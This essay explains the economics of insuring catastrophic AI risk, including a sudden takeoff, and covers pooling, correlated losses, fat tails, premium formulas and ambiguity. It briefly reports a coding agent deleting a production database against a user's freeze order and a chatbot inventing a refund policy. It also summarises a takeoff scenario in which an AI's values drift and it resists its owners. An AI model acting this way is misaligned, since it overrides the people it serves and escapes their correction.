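# The economics of insuring against catastrophic technological risk, including a sudden AI takeoff

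## The basics of insurance and of a sudden AI takeoff

Insurance is a contract in which one party pays a fixed sum, the premium, and the other promises to pay money if a particular loss occurs. The economics of insuring against catastrophic technological risk is the study of how well such contracts work when the loss is rare, enormous, and caused by a technology that is still changing. Examples include a reactor meltdown, a cyberattack that spreads to thousands of firms, and an accident with an advanced AI system. The hardest case is a sudden AI takeoff, in which AI capability rises too fast for people and institutions to adjust while it happens, typically because AI systems are doing the work of improving AI.

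### How insurance works

Car insurance illustrates most of the basic ideas. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 drivers each have a 1% chance per year of a crash costing $20,000. Each driver's expected loss, meaning the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, is $200 a year, although most drivers lose nothing and about one in a hundred loses $20,000. An insurer that covers all 10,000 can expect about 100 crashes a year, costing $2 million in total, and in roughly 19 years out of 20 the total will be within 20% of that figure. This is called pooling, and it turns each driver's uncertain loss into a fairly steady cost for the group.

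The premium has to be more than $200, and whatever it contains beyond expected loss is the loading. Part of the loading pays for staff and claims handling, part is a margin for uncertainty, and part pays investors for the capital that an insurer keeps against bad years. Regulators typically require enough capital to survive a loss so bad that it comes once in 200 years, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a long report on insuring AI. (Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which is in the business of insuring AI, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers. Their optimism about the market deserves some discount, though their vocabulary is the industry's own.)

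The 10,000 drivers' claims would total about $2.5 million in a one-in-200 year, so the insurer needs about $500,000 beyond expected losses. If investors want 8% a year on that money, it adds $4 to each driver's premium. If all the cars instead ran the same software, with a 1% chance each year that a faulty update would crash every one of them, each driver's expected loss would still be $200. But the insurer would owe either nothing or $200 million, so it would need about $198 million beyond expected losses, and the 8% return would add nearly $1,600 to each premium. The premium would be about nine times as high, even though no driver would be more likely to crash. Insurers call this accumulation risk, the danger that one event will produce claims on many policies. It matters far more for AI than for cars because many businesses build on the same few models.

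Insurers also set a policy limit, which is the most a policy will pay. A company with a $10 million limit and a $30 million loss must cover the other $20 million itself. Insurers also buy insurance from reinsurers, which take on part of the risk in return for part of the premium. Reinsurance lets a fairly small insurer sell a fairly large policy, and it spreads the losses from local disasters across a world market.

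Car insurance also distinguishes between first-party cover, for damage to the driver's own car, and third-party cover, for the driver's legal liability to others, such as an injured pedestrian. AI has already caused both kinds of loss. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database after a user had told it to freeze all changes, which was a first-party loss for the business that relied on it. Air Canada incurred a third-party liability when it had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented.

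### What a takeoff is

The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Writers have since used the phrase in different ways. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term for capability that goes to infinity in finite time. They call progress "self-sustaining acceleration" if it speeds up without any growth in human labour or computing power.

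The mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI systems do research, which in effect enlarges the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on what Chan and colleagues call r, the returns to research effort once AI does all of the research. Ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and if r is below 1, this difficulty outweighs the gains from a larger workforce and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress holds its pace, and if r is above 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the last. They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from the history of three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

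Several things could limit this feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research. Experiments need computing power, training runs take months, and some tasks may resist automation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that the loop can move only as fast as the slower of the share of research tasks AI can do at all and the amount of research it gets from each unit of computing on those tasks. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers the time needed to go once round the loop, and shows that growth towards infinity is impossible unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for the loop to sustain itself, each one-point gain on a standard index of AI capability would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The recent figure is about 9%, though rising. They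 call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies on speedups reported by engineers.

The best available estimate is that a takeoff has not begun, but nobody can rule one out in the next few years. The dispute about whether growth would become infinite matters less for insurance than it may seem, because a tenfold speedup would be enough to disrupt an insurer's business. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time.

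Older discussions use "foom" for a more specific scenario, which the economist Robin Hanson describes in *Foom Liability*. A single system working on its own improvement finds a huge and secret innovation that keeps producing gains across many kinds of task. Its values change along the way, and its owners either don't notice or fail to act until it can resist them. It ends by killing everyone. Hanson thinks this is less likely than some do. He lists the conditions because a scenario with so many of them should have many partial versions, and he wants to make developers pay heavily for those.

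Liability insurance pays when someone suffers harm for which the policyholder is legally liable, so a takeoff would not by itself trigger a payout. Chan and colleagues expect a takeoff to bring large benefits, including medical cures, as well as cyber and biological attacks, upheaval in the labour market and loss of human control over AI.

### What suddenness takes away

Insurers usually approach a new risk by selling a little cover, watching the claims, and selling more as their data improve. Cyber insurance developed this way. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) describes how insurers began without reliable data on computer crime and offered more useful cover as incidents accumulated. Trout and colleagues estimate that this learning took three decades.

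AI makes it harder to price insurance from past claims even without a takeoff. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task AI agents can finish on their own has been doubling about every four months, while claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. With a one-year lag, prices reflect systems that could handle tasks only about an eighth as long as current systems can. If progress were ten times faster, the same lag would cover ten years of progress at today's pace, and the claims data would describe a different technology.

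A sudden takeoff would also deprive insurers of time to react. Most policies run for a year, and at renewal the insurer can raise the price, narrow the cover or decline to renew. An insurer that misjudges one bad hurricane season can therefore recover some of its losses in the next. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration: slow ones last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff leaves time for dozens of renewals, so an insurer can treat it as an ordinary changing risk. A moderate one might leave time for one or two. In a fast one, the insurer remains bound by every policy it has already sold, at the old price, until the takeoff ends.

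However, AI capabilities produce insurance claims only once they have effects outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues stress that AI could rapidly get better at improving AI without matching gains in the rest of the economy. Chan and colleagues likewise allow that AI might be superhuman at tasks such as hacking or mathematics long before it is superhuman in general. Smaller losses could then come first and serve as a warning, which would help an insurer considerably in a two-year takeoff but hardly at all in a one-week takeoff.

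### A ladder of losses

Arguments about insuring AI often go wrong because the two sides are picturing disasters of different sizes. The size boundaries below follow Trout and colleagues, who treat them as rules of thumb.

| Rung | Rough size | Example | Who could carry it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | Up to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | A chatbot's false promise; a wrongful-death suit | An insurer with reinsurance |
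| Insurance-industry catastrophes | From hundreds of millions to about $50 billion | The CrowdStrike computer outage of 2024 | Private insurers together, with strain towards the top |
| Losses beyond private capacity | Above about $50 billion | The attacks of 11 September 2001; COVID-19 | Mostly governments |
| Human extinction | No meaningful figure | Permanent loss of control over AI, at its worst | Nobody |

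The third rung covers a very wide range of losses. Trout and colleagues put American losses from the 2001 attacks at roughly $150 billion in 2026 dollars and those from COVID-19 at roughly $20 trillion, more than a hundred times as much, so a scheme that could handle losses like those from the attacks might be useless for a pandemic. Grouping losses by size can also put very different events together. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit over the text it had used to train its models. That amount would put the settlement on the second rung, but it came from a commercial dispute about a deliberate practice and had little in common with an outage that hits thousands of firms on the same morning.

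The word "catastrophic" is especially confusing because insurers and writers on AI policy use it for losses of different sizes. For insurers, it starts at the second rung, with an improbable loss of a few hundred million dollars. Writers on AI policy mostly use it for the third and fourth rungs, and Chan and colleagues include outcomes as severe as human extinction. A company could truthfully advertise cover for "catastrophic AI risk" with a limit of $300 million, and a reader who knew the term from AI policy would badly misunderstand what it was selling.

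Extinction is on the ladder even though no contract could pay for it, because contracts do more than pay claims. Trout and colleagues concede that no institution can insure against extinction, but suggest that covering lesser dangers correlated with it may still help to control them. If they are right, the coverage helps only by changing what developers do beforehand.

### Four contracts and three jobs

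A developer's liability policy is third-party cover for a company that builds AI models. If the company's system injures other people and the company owes money under a court judgment or settlement, the insurer pays it, up to the policy's limit. Developers want more cover than they can get. EconoFact cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI could not buy as much as its potential lawsuits might require.

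A firm that uses AI can insure against its own losses with a first-party policy. If a bank's AI agent corrupts its records, the bank can claim for the repair and the lost business without anyone having to sue.

Investors in a catastrophe bond put up money in advance. The money sits in a trust and earns them above-market interest, but if a defined disaster occurs, they lose some or all of it to pay claims. Because the money is already set aside, payment doesn't depend on whether the payer is still solvent after the disaster. Tying up the full sum is expensive, which is partly why these bonds remain a small share of most markets.

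The fourth contract is a hedge, a holding that pays off when the rest of one's fortunes fall. A household or an investor could buy one against a takeoff without dealing with an AI company. Hanson, in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, suggests splitting shares in broad index funds into two claims: one becomes the share if a defined event happens, the other if it does not. His sample event is a fall in labour-force participation from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. If, to use invented prices, a $100 share splits into a $4 claim on the event happening and a $96 claim on it not happening, a worker who spends $400 on the $4 claims owns 100 whole shares if the event occurs and loses the $400 if it does not. The buyer of a $96 claim gets a $100 share if the event does not occur, and the $4 difference is in effect an insurance premium. It is uncertain what the worker's shares would be worth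 in a world where hardly anyone works.

These contracts may compensate victims, spread a loss over more people or over time, or change how somebody behaves. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes the last two. Insurance is widely accepted to spread loss, but whether it makes accidents rarer is disputed because of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. An insurer can counter moral hazard with inspections, conditions and discounts for safer practice. Trout, who also works for AIUC, says insurance has a net regulatory effect when these measures outweigh the moral hazard. A developer's liability policy could in principle compensate victims, spread loss and change the developer's behavior. An own-loss policy pays nothing to injured third parties, though it may make the firm more or less careful. The household hedge spreads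 loss without changing the developer's conduct, and the same is largely true of a catastrophe bond unless its price or terms depend on what the developer does.

An insurance contract can reduce risk, only move it, or hide it. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm (the numbers are invented), which is an expected loss of $10 million a year. If an insurer covers all of that harm and nothing else changes, the expected loss moves to the insurer. If the insurer also requires controls that cut the chance to 0.6%, the expected loss falls to $6 million. If the developer instead takes less care once insured and the chance rises to 1.3%, the expected loss grows to $13 million, while the developer's own accounts look healthier than before. Risk is hidden when the harm happens to fall under an old general-liability policy that neither names AI nor excludes it, which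 insurers call silent coverage. The insurer has charged nothing for the risk and holds no capital against it, so the expected loss of $10 million a year appears in nobody's accounts.

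## What makes a catastrophe insurable

Insurers refuse some risks at any price. Textbooks explain the refusals by describing the risk an insurer would ideally want, and ordinary car insurance comes close to it:

1. There are many similar exposures, and one loss doesn't make another more likely.
2. The loss is accidental, at least from the policyholder's point of view.
3. The loss is definite, so both sides can agree when and where it happened and what it cost.
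4. The insurer can calculate the chance of a loss.
5. Buyers can afford a premium that covers the expected loss and the loading.

*Ideal Requisites for Insurability*, a textbook chapter, also lists the requirement that a risk cannot produce a catastrophe, but treats its list as an ideal that most insured risks meet only roughly. Hurricane insurance exists even though it would fail a strict reading of this requirement. Governments can stray further from the ideal than private insurers because they can make cover compulsory and subsidise it from taxes.

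The industry's own checklist is longer, with nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. A report from the think tank CSIS, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, uses them to explain the state of AI insurance. Five concern the losses: whether they are random, how large they can get, how large they are on average, how often they occur, and whether the buyer knows much more about them than the insurer does. Two concern the market: whether insurers can charge enough and whether they will offer high enough limits. The last two concern law and public policy.

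Insurability also depends on the insurer. Berliner and Bühlmann (1986), in *Subjective determination of limits of insurability on the grounds of strategic planning*, tied it to the insurer's own plans. A large insurer can survive a loss that would bankrupt a small one, and two insurers of the same size may disagree about how much they are willing to lose in a year. In the AI market of 2026, for example, insurers with the same thin data made different choices. According to *The coverage gap*, in the newsletter aicentral, AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies, while HSB, a division of the reinsurer Munich Re, began selling AI liability cover to small firms.

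The Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied Berliner's criteria to generative AI and called its verdicts subjective. Three problems stand out in its summary: the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and the gap between what buyers and insurers know. These verdicts concern business use of AI in general, including chatbots that give wrong answers, so a takeoff would presumably meet the criteria less well.

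### Four disasters against the list

| Criterion | Plane crash | Reactor accident | Defect in a widely used AI model | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent exposures | Yes | Few reactors, mostly independent | Many users, but they share the defect | No |
| Accidental loss | Usually | Usually | Usually | The harm may be; the speedup is not |
| Definite loss | Yes | Partly, since illness can appear decades later | Partly, since errors can build up unnoticed | Doubtful |
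| Calculable chance | Yes, from long records | Roughly, from engineering models and a few accidents | Barely | No |
| Affordable premium | Yes | Only with state support, in the United States | For small limits | Unknown |

A plane crash is a catastrophe in the everyday sense, yet it's close to an ideal risk to insure. Thousands of airliners fly every day, a crash happens at a definite time and place, and the number of people on board limits most of the damage. Crashes aren't fully independent of one another. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, and the same flight-control software contributed to both. But the losses came one aircraft at a time, and regulators grounded the fleet before a third crash.

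Nuclear power is harder to insure because there are so few reactors. CSIS counts roughly a hundred commercial reactors in the United States, so even if their risks were completely independent, an insurer would have a small pool and little experience of severe accidents. Private insurers would not cover the early plants at a price utilities could afford, and the government intervened.

A defective AI model may meet only part of the first requirement. There may be many thousands of exposures, far more than with reactors, but a flaw in the model is present in all of them from the start. A provider that hosts its own model can partly offset this by withdrawing a faulty version everywhere within hours, which is much easier than recalling cars. That helps with errors that do their damage slowly. It helps much less with an agent that deletes databases, and hardly at all with models that users have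 downloaded and run themselves.

It can also be hard to decide how many separate losses a defect has caused. Suppose a policy pays up to $10 million per event after the policyholder bears the first $100,000, and a chatbot gives 2,000 customers the same wrong advice, costing them $20,000 each, or $40 million in total. If this is one event, the insurer pays $10 million. If it is 2,000 events, each loss is below $100,000 and the insurer pays nothing. Insurers settle such questions with aggregation clauses, which define when several losses count as one. Trout and colleagues recommend that AI policies specify what losses must have in common to be combined.

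A sudden AI takeoff meets almost none of these conditions. An insurer can't pool it with other takeoffs and has no record from which to estimate its probability. It also wouldn't be straightforwardly accidental, because the developers would have sought the speedup even if they had not wanted the harm. Anthropic, for example, relies on its own AI in building its next models and, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, warned investors that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

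### Why pooling fails when losses are correlated

Correlation matters more than the other criteria here because it undermines the arithmetic behind pooling. Let σ be the standard deviation of one policy's annual loss, a measure of how far the loss typically is from its average. Let ρ be the correlation between the losses on any two policies, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

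The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the total loss on n policies has two parts. Each policy contributes its own variance, σ², and there are n of these. Each ordered pair of policies contributes a covariance, ρσ², and there are n(n − 1) of those. Dividing the sum by n² gives the variance of the average loss per policy, and taking the square root gives its standard deviation:

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

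If ρ is 0, this becomes σ/√n, which shrinks towards zero as the insurer adds policies. With 1,000 policies it is about 0.03σ. If ρ is 0.2, it is about 0.45σ with the same number of policies, which is the spread that five independent policies would give. Selling a million more would barely change it, because the ρ under the square root doesn't shrink with n.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of its total annual payout is about $31 million. If the correlation between any two firms' losses is 0.2, the standard deviation is about $446 million.

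The AI market could produce a correlation of 0.2. Trout and colleagues report that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. Suppose that these providers split 80% of the 1,000 firms equally, and that a provider-wide defect costs every customer of that provider $10 million. The correlation then depends on how much of each customer's 1% risk comes from such defects rather than from the firm's own mistakes.

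| Share of a customer's risk from provider-wide defects | Average correlation between firms | Standard deviation of the average loss | Independent policies with the same spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.03σ | 1,000 |
| A tenth | 0.02 | 0.15σ | 45 |
| Half | 0.11 | 0.33σ | 9 |
| All | 0.21 | 0.46σ | 5 |

CSIS compares a pool of this kind to one large policyholder rather than a thousand small ones. That slightly overstates the problem on these numbers, because there are three providers and some firms use none of them. But even if provider-wide defects make up only a tenth of the risk, the insurer loses more than 95% of the benefit of having so many customers.

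Worse, the insurer might not notice this risk for decades. In the row where half the risk comes from provider-wide defects, each provider has a 0.5% chance of one per year, so the insurer would wait about 67 years on average for the first. In an ordinary year it would see about six scattered claims, pay $60 million instead of the $100 million it had expected, and conclude that its losses were independent and its business very profitable. When a provider-wide defect did occur, 267 firms would claim at once, for about $2.7 billion. Past claims are therefore poor evidence about accumulation risk, and an insurer has to find out which models its customers use. CSIS cites a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association in which underwriters were collecting little of this information.

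Reinsurance can partly solve this problem by pooling AI risk with unrelated risks, such as hurricanes and earthquakes. Spreading policies across countries, which works for storms, does little to diversify a defect in one provider's model, because businesses in many countries use the same models. If a hundred insurers and reinsurers each took 1% of the $2.7 billion loss, each would pay $27 million, which they could manage alongside their other claims. Correlation within AI insurance therefore makes the risk expensive to insure and forces insurers to hold it in small shares, but the risk remains insurable. Reinsurance stops being enough when the loss is too large for all the insurers and reinsurers together, or when the same event also hits their other policies and their investments, and a takeoff could do both.

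Trout and colleagues are optimistic about AI insurance, but they recommend that insurers exclude accumulation risks that are currently uninsurable, such as losses from the failure of an upstream model provider. A policy that followed this advice would cover damage caused by a firm's own badly configured agent, but not losses from an underlying model that failed everywhere. The exclusion seems sensible for an insurer trying to stay solvent, but it means that a growing market in AI policies could leave the most worrying correlated losses uninsured.

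### When one loss can outweigh all the others

Pooling can fail even for independent losses if the largest ones are large enough. Losses have a fat tail when the chance of a very large one falls slowly with size. In a common version, the chance of a loss above x is proportional to 1/x^α, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. Losses above $2 billion are a quarter as likely as losses above $1 billion if α is 2, and half as likely if α is 1.

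When a pool of such policies has a terrible year, the usual cause is one enormous claim rather than many moderately bad ones. Roughly speaking, for the average claim over n policies to exceed some ruinously high level x, a single claim must exceed nx, and any of the n policies could produce it. The chance of this is therefore about n × 1/n^α, or n^(1 − α), times the chance that a single policy's claim exceeds x. With 1,000 policies, pooling cuts the chance to a thousandth if α is 2 and leaves it unchanged if α is 1. If α is 0.5, an extreme case in which the expected loss is infinite, pooling makes the chance about 32 times as high.

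Real policies have limits, which cut off the tail and make pooling work again. But the insurer may need many customers before it does. Take the extreme case, with α at 0.5, and suppose that each policy has a limit of $1 billion and a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a claim above $10 million. The insurer holds $10 million of capital for each policy it sells. Ignoring premium income, its chance of running out of money in a year is:

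- 1 policy: about 1 in 1,000
- 10 policies: about 1 in 300
- 100 policies: about 1 in 100
- 200 policies: about 1 in 5,000

With up to 100 policies, one claim at the limit would ruin the insurer, and each new policy adds another chance of such a claim. With 200 policies, the insurer has $2 billion, so ruin would take two such claims in the same year. An insurer starting from nothing therefore faces a risk of ruin that rises before it falls, and may decide not to start. Several insurers could merge their pools to get past 100 policies, but only if there are enough buyers. Many thousands of businesses use AI, but few companies build the most advanced models, so a pool made up only of those developers might never grow large enough.

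Nobody knows how fat the tail of AI losses is. CSIS cites four cases with amounts spanning about six orders of magnitude: C$812 for Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake fraud, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It wrongly attributes them all to AI confidently generating false content. Fraudsters used AI to deceive Arup's staff, and Anthropic's settlement concerned pirated copies of books that it had downloaded and kept. Nobody has paid the $110 million that the plaintiff sought from Google. Four famous cases of different kinds aren't enough to establish the shape of a distribution, but they make it hard to defend a confident estimate of the average loss.

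### How much cover there is

Insurance capacity is the capital that insurers and reinsurers are willing to commit to a type of risk, so it depends on their appetite for that risk as well as their wealth. CSIS notes that a large company can buy billions of dollars of cover in mature lines such as property, but specialist AI policies stop at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models goes up to $50 million, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report. The largest figure for an AI developer is older. In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

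A policy may also cover less than its limit suggests. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes policies that cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the policyholder can't explain. The black-box exclusion could remove much of the coverage, since even developers can't fully explain what their models do.

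According to aicentral, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. He worries about a provider's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. An insurer can cap what it owes one company by writing a limit into the policy, but that doesn't cap the total across many policies. The total may still be manageable if each claim is small, since 10,000 claims of $50,000 come to $500 million. If the industry instead sells 10,000 policies with limits of $10 million each, and a single defect exhausts them all, it owes $100 billion, about twice the upper bound that Trout and colleagues suggest private insurers could carry between them.

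Many claims about a shortage of AI insurance come from people who sell or broker it, and they have reasons to stress both the danger and the unmet demand. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the *Journal* that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Nick Studer of the broker Marsh Risk also sees too little capacity but says this is changing. Trout and colleagues think limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates on data, standards and testing. Today's low limits don't rule this out, because insurers already commit billions to individual customers elsewhere. They would need more confidence about what they were covering before doing the same for AI.

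Anthropic filed a registration statement in 2026, before selling shares to the public. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, the company warns that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have enough capacity or expertise to insure harm on that scale. It adds that it may be unable to buy some AI liability cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

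The statement is striking because Anthropic has an obvious interest in being insurable, but it's weak evidence of how much insurers could pay. Companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, and Anthropic gives no figure for the harm or the industry's capacity in the quoted passage. The reference to both capacity and expertise is more useful. Better testing and data could improve insurers' expertise enough to persuade them to offer $1 billion where they now offer $50 million, but a loss of several trillion dollars would exceed what private insurers could pay even if they understood the risk perfectly.

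## How insurers price a loss that has never happened

An insurer with no past claims to go on can still work out a premium, because claims data help with only part of the sum. For a rare and very large loss:

premium = pL + rK + costs

Here p is the chance that the loss occurs during the policy year and L is what the insurer would then pay, so pL is the expected loss. K is the capital that the insurer holds in case it has to pay, and r is the return above safe interest that investors want for putting that capital at risk. (In takeoff models, r instead stands for returns to research effort.) The last term covers staff, brokers and claims handling, and the examples below leave it out.

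### The premium for a $2 billion policy

Suppose a developer of advanced AI buys a policy that pays $2 billion if its systems cause a catastrophe, and the chance of this is 0.5% a year. (These numbers, like those in the other worked examples, are invented.) The expected loss is $10 million a year. An insurer that charged only $10 million would break even over many centuries, but the catastrophe could come in the first year, and the insurer would then need $2 billion at once. With so few developers to insure, it can't rely on pooled premiums to supply the money. The safest course is full collateral, which means holding the entire $2 billion from the start.

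If investors want an extra 6% a year for risking that $2 billion, the cost of capital is $120 million. The premium is then $130 million, or 6.5% of the limit, and more than 90% of it does not depend on how likely the catastrophe is.

If p doubles to 1%, the expected loss rises to $20 million and the premium to $140 million, an increase of only about 8%. If p stays the same but nervous investors demand 9% instead of 6%, the premium rises by 46%, to $190 million. A high premium for such a policy is therefore poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely.

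An insurer can hold less capital than the policy's full limit if it pools the policy with many unrelated risks. The premium is then lower and more sensitive to the probability of a loss.

| Capital held | Premium if p is 0.5% | Premium if p is 1% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $130 million | $140 million | 8% |
| $1 billion | $70 million | $80 million | 14% |
| $200 million | $22 million | $32 million | 45% |

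Researchers who model natural disasters often use a different rule, which ignores K and bases the loading on how much the loss varies. *Dynamic Financial Analysis (DFA) of General Insurers under Climate Change* (2025), for example, sets the premium at the expected loss plus 0.55 standard deviations, a multiple taken from survey research. On the $2 billion policy, this gives $88 million if p is 0.5% and $129 million if p is 1%, an increase of 48%. So price depends only weakly on probability only when the insurer has to set aside most of the limit. A takeoff is probably such a case, since it would affect most of the insurer's other policies and investments.

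Quotes for AI catastrophe cover are scarce. Trout reports from conversations with insurers that a few might offer developers up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit. Cyber policies typically cost 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit, and professional cover for technology companies costs 0.3% to 3%. Trout expects that insurers would not offer catastrophe cover above about $500 million. So although his range includes the 6.5% in the example, it does not confirm that anyone would sell a $2 billion policy at that price.

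These quotes alone are not enough to infer a probability, because the price also depends on how much collateral the insurer plans to hold. If the insurers planned to hold full collateral and wanted an extra 6% on it, their quotes imply a p between zero and 4%. If they planned to hold only a tenth of the limit, the same quotes imply a p between 5.4% and 9.4%. An insurer who thinks an AI catastrophe is nearly impossible and one who expects it within twenty years could therefore both have quoted a price in Trout's range.

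### When nobody agrees on the probability

The examples so far treat p as known. Insurers charge more when it isn't, and the extra charge is an ambiguity loading. The best-known evidence comes from Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, who brought together surveys of actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers. One survey asked underwriters to price liability cover for the owner of an underground tank of toxic chemicals. The best estimate was always a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, so the expected loss was always $10,000. In some versions all the experts agreed on the probability, and in others they disagreed widely. The surveys varied the certainty of the loss in a similar way. The underwriters' average answers implied these premiums:

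| | Experts agree on the loss | The loss is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on the probability | $17,500 | $24,400 |
| Experts disagree on the probability | $27,000 | $32,300 |

Disagreement about the probability raised the premium by 54% on its own, and both kinds of uncertainty together raised it by 85%. The underwriters had instructions to leave out overheads and profit.

Insurers have a sound reason for some of this. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $10 million each, and p, the probability of a claim on each policy, is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. Expected claims are $50 million if the lower figure is right and $150 million if the higher one is. Selling more policies averages out bad luck, but it doesn't correct a wrong estimate of p, because the error affects every policy.

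That reasoning does not apply when either every policy pays out or none does. The insurer is then making a single large bet, with a 1% chance of losing on average, and disagreement about that chance should make no difference to someone who cares only about the money. Yet actuaries in another of the surveys added most for disagreement in this case, when pricing a warranty on 100,000 computer components that each cost $100 to repair. When the 1% chance of failure was disputed, the median premium was about twice the expected loss if the components failed independently and 11 times the expected loss if they all failed at once. When the 1% was agreed, the median premium was 5% above the expected loss for independent failures and 22% above it for simultaneous ones.

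Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that managers avoid ambiguity partly because others will judge their decisions afterwards, and an insolvency would damage their careers. The sizes of the effects are less reliable than their direction. Between 14 and 22 actuaries priced each warranty scenario, the contracts were hypothetical, and only 9% of the reinsurers approached gave usable answers.

The loadings may also compound. One actuary's notes showed a "confidence factor" of 1.25 for an ambiguous risk. If the underwriter and the reinsurer each added another 25% without knowing the actuary had already done so, the final price would be 95% higher, rather than 25% higher. Kunreuther and colleagues recommend that actuaries disclose their adjustments to avoid this.

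Insurers respond to some kinds of ambiguity by refusing cover instead of raising the price. In follow-up interviews, reinsurers said they would probably cover an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed, for more money. They tended to decline at any price if they suspected that they were missing something important or couldn't tell how good their information was. Advanced AI involves both kinds of ambiguity. Experts disagree in public about takeoff, which an insurer could charge for, but developers also know things about their unreleased models that outsiders don't, which is the kind of gap that led reinsurers to decline cover.

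Ambiguity can also raise the capital K. *Ambiguity and insurance*, a theoretical paper from the London School of Economics, models an insurer that must keep its chance of ruin low across a range of estimates. It describes general conditions under which a more ambiguous set of policies needs at least as much capital as a less ambiguous one. With full collateral, K is already at its maximum, so ambiguity can raise the price only through p or r.

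### The dismal theorem

Economists also worry that the expected harm from a disaster with no precedent might not even be finite. Weitzman (2009) raised this possibility in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, with an argument known as the dismal theorem. Someone who has to learn from limited data how widely outcomes vary can't rule out that they vary much more than the data suggest. Allowing for this fattens the tail of the forecast, and further learning reduces the effect but never fully removes it.

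An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. Suppose that each time a disaster halves what society can consume, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable, and that each further halving is half as likely as the one before. Each halving then adds twice as much as the previous one to the expected value of an extra dollar in the disaster, so the total grows without limit. Society should apparently pay any amount to carry one more dollar into that future. If each further halving were only a tenth as likely as the last, the additions would shrink and the total would be finite. In Weitzman's model, the probabilities eventually fall more slowly than by any fixed factor, so the total is infinite for anyone who is at all averse to risk.

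Critics reply that the infinity depends on letting consumption fall to zero while the value of an extra dollar rises without limit. Nobody spends everything they have to slightly reduce a tiny chance of extinction, and if the worst outcome is only finitely bad, the total is finite too. This seems right, but the total then depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome is assumed to be. In the example, stopping after 20 halvings instead of 10 makes the total about 1,000 times as large, and data on ordinary times can't show which is correct.

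For an insurer, the policy limit serves the same purpose as that floor. The expected payout on a $2 billion policy is $2 billion multiplied by p, however bad the disaster gets, so the dismal theorem doesn't prevent insurers from pricing AI catastrophe cover. The theorem applies to the harm above the limit, which the public bears, and to how much a government should spend on preventing that harm. Its one effect on the premium is indirect: investors want a higher r for a risk that would strike when the rest of their wealth had collapsed and they would miss the money most.

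### Substitutes for a claims record

The formula still needs values for p and L. One way to estimate them is with a causal model, which splits a disaster into the steps that must all happen and estimates each step separately. For instance, a laboratory accident causes a pandemic only if a worker becomes infected, the infection leaves the building, and the virus then spreads widely. There may be decent data on each step even if the whole chain has never occurred. But errors multiply. If there are four steps and each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the final estimate could be 81 times too high or too low.

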